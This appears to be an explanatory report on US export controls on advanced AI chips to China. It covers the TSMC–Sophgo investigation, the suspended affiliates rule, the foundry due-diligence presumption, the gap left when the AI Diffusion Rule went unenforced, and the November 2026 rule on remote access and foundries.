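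TSMC's defence, in its report for 2025, is that it has limited knowledge of who ends up using its customers' chips and may be unable to verify for itself the performance figures on which many export controls depend. The first point is a fair answer to a charge of supplying Huawei, because the Huawei rule depends on what the seller knew. It is a weaker answer under the general controls on AI chips for China, which depend on what the chip can do and where it is going, because TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. The second point matters more under those controls, but being deceived about a chip's performance may reduce a penalty without removing liability. TSMC warns investors that it could be found in violation if a customer's product turns out to have needed a licence.

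The investigation appears to be unresolved. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* and its report for 2025 describe the matter in almost the same words, and according to both, the company was still answering the authorities' requests for information. The later report lists only a patent dispute among TSMC's material legal proceedings, but an investigation can continue for years before it becomes a proceeding. In a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 6 August 2026, Moolenaar still referred to a "potential" $1 billion penalty, and there has been no sign of a settlement since. Kessler had told senators at his nomination hearing in February 2025 that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern".

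## What listing companies by name leaves open

### Affiliates that BIS has not named

BIS listed ten Zhipu companies by name. If Zhipu had set up an eleventh the following week, a US exporter could have sold it an ordinary laptop on the same terms as to any other Chinese firm, provided the laptop was not meant for a listed company.

In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its affiliates rule, which automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). Indirect stakes count, and BIS adds together the stakes of different listed companies. If Zhipu owned 30% of a new firm and Sophgo owned 20%, the restrictions would apply to the firm even though neither controlled it. They would also apply to any company in which that firm held at least half the shares, and so on down the chain of ownership.

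The rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. BIS drafted the suspension so that the rule would return automatically when the year ended. Shortly before then, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. In December 2026, a Zhipu subsidiary not named on the list is therefore still not covered by it.

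BIS gave no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the truce between Washington and Beijing. On 9 November, China likewise extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months. Its commerce ministry said this implemented an agreement from the two sides' eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The affiliates rule looks like part of a bargain between the two governments, and whether it returns in January probably depends more on the talks than on anything Zhipu or Sophgo does.

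Even if it were in force, the rule would not cover a company in which listed firms held 49%. It probably would not have covered Sophgo's orders from TSMC either, because Sophgo could have acted for Huawei even if Huawei owned none of its shares.

### What a foundry must now check

BIS wrote the Foundry Due Diligence Rule for customers like that and announced it alongside the Sophgo listings. In 2023 it had advised foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that make up a circuit) and high-bandwidth memory. But BIS conceded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the legal performance limits. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company package it into something much more powerful. The foundry might not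 be able to check, because some contracts forbid it to analyse the customer's design files, and performance is hard to judge from those files anyway.

The new rule starts from something the foundry always knows, which is the manufacturing process it used. It covers logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, if the foundry makes them with 16/14-nanometre technology or anything newer. It also covers those with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. When a foundry or a packaging company wants to export one of these chips, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip meant for a data centre, whatever the customer says. The January 2025 rule gave it three ways to overcome this presumption:

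1. The chip's designer is one that BIS has "approved" or that counts as "authorized", and it attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

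Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. BIS began with 33, among them Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. A designer can be authorised without vetting if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a friendly country, has no parent in China or another embargoed country, and agrees to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Originally, a designer could be authorised after 13 April 2026 only if it had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. Chinese designers cannot obtain either status.

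The foundry can estimate the transistor count without the customer's design. It multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds the results for all the dies in the package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The dies that reached Huawei would have failed this test by a wide margin. TSMC's 7-nanometre technology fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of 665 square millimetres, the size of those in the Ascend 910C, counts as having about 60 billion transistors. Sophgo could not have used the designer route either, because it is a Chinese company. TSMC would therefore have had to apply for a licence even if it had believed everything Sophgo told it.

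A front company in Taiwan or Europe is harder to catch, because it could become authorised by hiding its Chinese owner. BIS's main safeguard is a quarterly report that the foundry must file on each authorised designer for which it makes chips that are controlled or presumed to be. Foundries do not have to file reports on approved designers. The report gives the designer's name and address, the products and the quantities sold. It includes a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer is on a US screening list, whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes" answer, it has to investigate before going ahead. The first reports were due by 31 May 2025.

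### The licence requirement behind the presumption

The presumption determines what kind of chip the foundry is treated as exporting, but a separate provision determines whether it needs a licence. In January 2025 that provision was in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published the day before the foundry rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions including those for close allies and small orders. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, describes the two rules as working together.

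Suppose an unknown design firm in Singapore orders a 7-nanometre die from TSMC and plans to have an unapproved company package it. TSMC cannot overcome the presumption that the die is an AI chip. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an AI chip for Singapore needed a licence, so BIS could examine the customer before the chip was shipped. Without that worldwide requirement, the chip needs a licence only if the firm has a Chinese parent, and TSMC doesn't know whether it does.

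BIS in practice removed the requirement on 13 May 2025, when it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule's obligations were due to begin two days later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule had been unpopular with industry and allied governments. But BIS kept the rule's text in the regulations, and the announcement left foundries unsure whether they still needed licences.

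The announcement also cast doubt on an older control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the buyer was in another country. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved most of this requirement into a different part of the regulations, so some exporters wondered whether BIS had stopped enforcing it too. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS told them it had not. It said that non-enforcement applied only to destination-based controls, in deals that involved no company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

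That guidance did not cover foundries. Elizabeth Warren wrote to BIS on 17 July 2026 that the agency had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it work. She argued that TSMC could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries, as it had when Huawei obtained its dies. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, she also wrote that BIS had first uploaded a set of questions and answers issued on 17 June under a file name beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently for "Foundry Due Diligence", and later changed the name without explanation. The document did not mention the gap, and Warren asked BIS for all its drafts.

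John Moolenaar's letter, which the House Select Committee on China released in August, is less definite about the law. He wrote that the May 2025 announcement had "created ambiguity" about whether foundries could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. He added that many in the semiconductor industry already appeared to treat the worldwide licence requirement as still binding on foundries. He worried that the rest might adopt the looser reading, or use it as a defence if BIS later tried to punish them. He suggested that BIS either confirm the requirement in guidance or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies.

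The two letters conflict less than they seem to, because Warren was writing about what BIS would enforce and Moolenaar about what companies did. Warren seems to have been right about enforcement. BIS said in its guidance that it was not enforcing destination-based controls where no Chinese company was involved, and a foundry dealing with a well-disguised front would think none was. But foundries had good reasons to be cautious while the requirement was still in the regulations, especially TSMC, because the Sophgo investigation was still open. The legal gap was therefore probably real but smaller in practice, though neither letter shows how many chips went through it.

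BIS's answer left the matter unresolved. Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. According to Warren, he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. He was right about the front company, but the foundry rule was meant to help when nobody yet knows that the customer is a front company.

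### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese developer can also use an advanced chip without buying or importing it, by renting time on a server in a country such as Malaysia. Export rules generally apply when someone ships an item or transfers it to someone else, so an Entity List entry does not straightforwardly cover this kind of rental.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, regulates rented computing through controls on the chips. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips when the seller has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company a significant amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and the rule treats companies from Macau and the other embargoed countries the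 same way. Indirect access counts, so a cloud company cannot avoid the requirement by renting through a reseller. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses in the H200 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them. That is enough to run models for many customers, but far fewer than leading developers use for training. Data centres networked to work as a single unit count together, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a large cluster into several small ones on paper.

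The conditions still apply after the chips are sold. If a data centre buys them for European customers and later rents a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already providing this much to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS says they will otherwise "face future export restrictions". It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

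This requirement applies whether or not BIS has put the Chinese customer on the Entity List. A data centre in Malaysia needs the same licence to serve DeepSeek or Moonshot AI as to serve Zhipu. The rule affects Zhipu mainly if its Chinese cloud suppliers run its work on advanced chips outside China.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

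BIS seems not to have written the rule, which its announcement described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said they had never seen that before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Moolenaar still welcomed the rule as "an important step" in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

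### Fewer ways around the presumption

The November 2026 rule formally repeals the worldwide licence requirement that Warren and Moolenaar had written about. In the Singapore example, TSMC now needs a licence because Singapore is one of the five added countries, whether or not anyone has found out who really owns the design firm. BIS also kept the AI Diffusion Rule's extension of the foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips to every destination, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development. US rules can therefore still apply to a chip made in Taiwan when the foundry sells it to a third country.

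BIS tightened the foundry rule itself by reducing the ways to overcome the presumption. The change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Before 19 November, a Chinese designer could not count as trusted, but it could still get a chip made without a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed a low transistor count. TSMC can no longer clear affected Chinese customers' chips by checking their technical characteristics, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. It now needs a licence for them unless an exception applies.

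Within a day or so, TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Chinese designers will generally have to use the much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable.

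Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November, two years after the discovery of the die in Huawei's processor. Reuters could not verify how they had arranged this. They may have been ordering chips well within the limits, so this isn't evidence of another case like Sophgo's. But it does show that the American order of November 2024 and the original foundry rule had not cut Chinese AI chip designers off from TSMC's advanced processes.

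TSMC has also issued new guidance instructing staff to check a customer's parent company, main shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes, including when the order comes through a subsidiary or intermediary in Taiwan, the United States, Europe or Japan. A front company in one of those places might otherwise have passed as an authorised designer.

The rule also covers many chips that have little to do with AI data centres. CSIS pointed out that even the original version covered chips with other functions if they used 16/14-nanometre technology or newer, as phone processors and the chips that run driver-assistance systems in cars often do. A typical phone processor has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so a Chinese designer could previously have avoided the licence requirement by having an approved company package it. With that route closed, TSMC would need a licence to make the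 same processor, although its performance had not changed. BIS could grant licences for such chips, but the designer would have to wait for a decision and might be refused.

Foreign manufacturers also stand to lose orders. The South Korean trade paper ETNews reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and on Korean packaging companies, which had used the approved-packager route to quickly handle orders from designers in third countries (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

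Industry can send BIS formal comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests companies challenge the 12-million threshold and the way BIS adds linked data centres together. It also objects to what it calls the rule's "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Those assertions could matter a great deal to data centres that rented out chips believing no licence was necessary.

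Beijing has warned Washington of retaliation, according to The Straits Times. It will soon have a chance to retaliate, because China's suspension of its controls on the 16 American entities and the US suspension of the affiliates rule both expire around 10 January.
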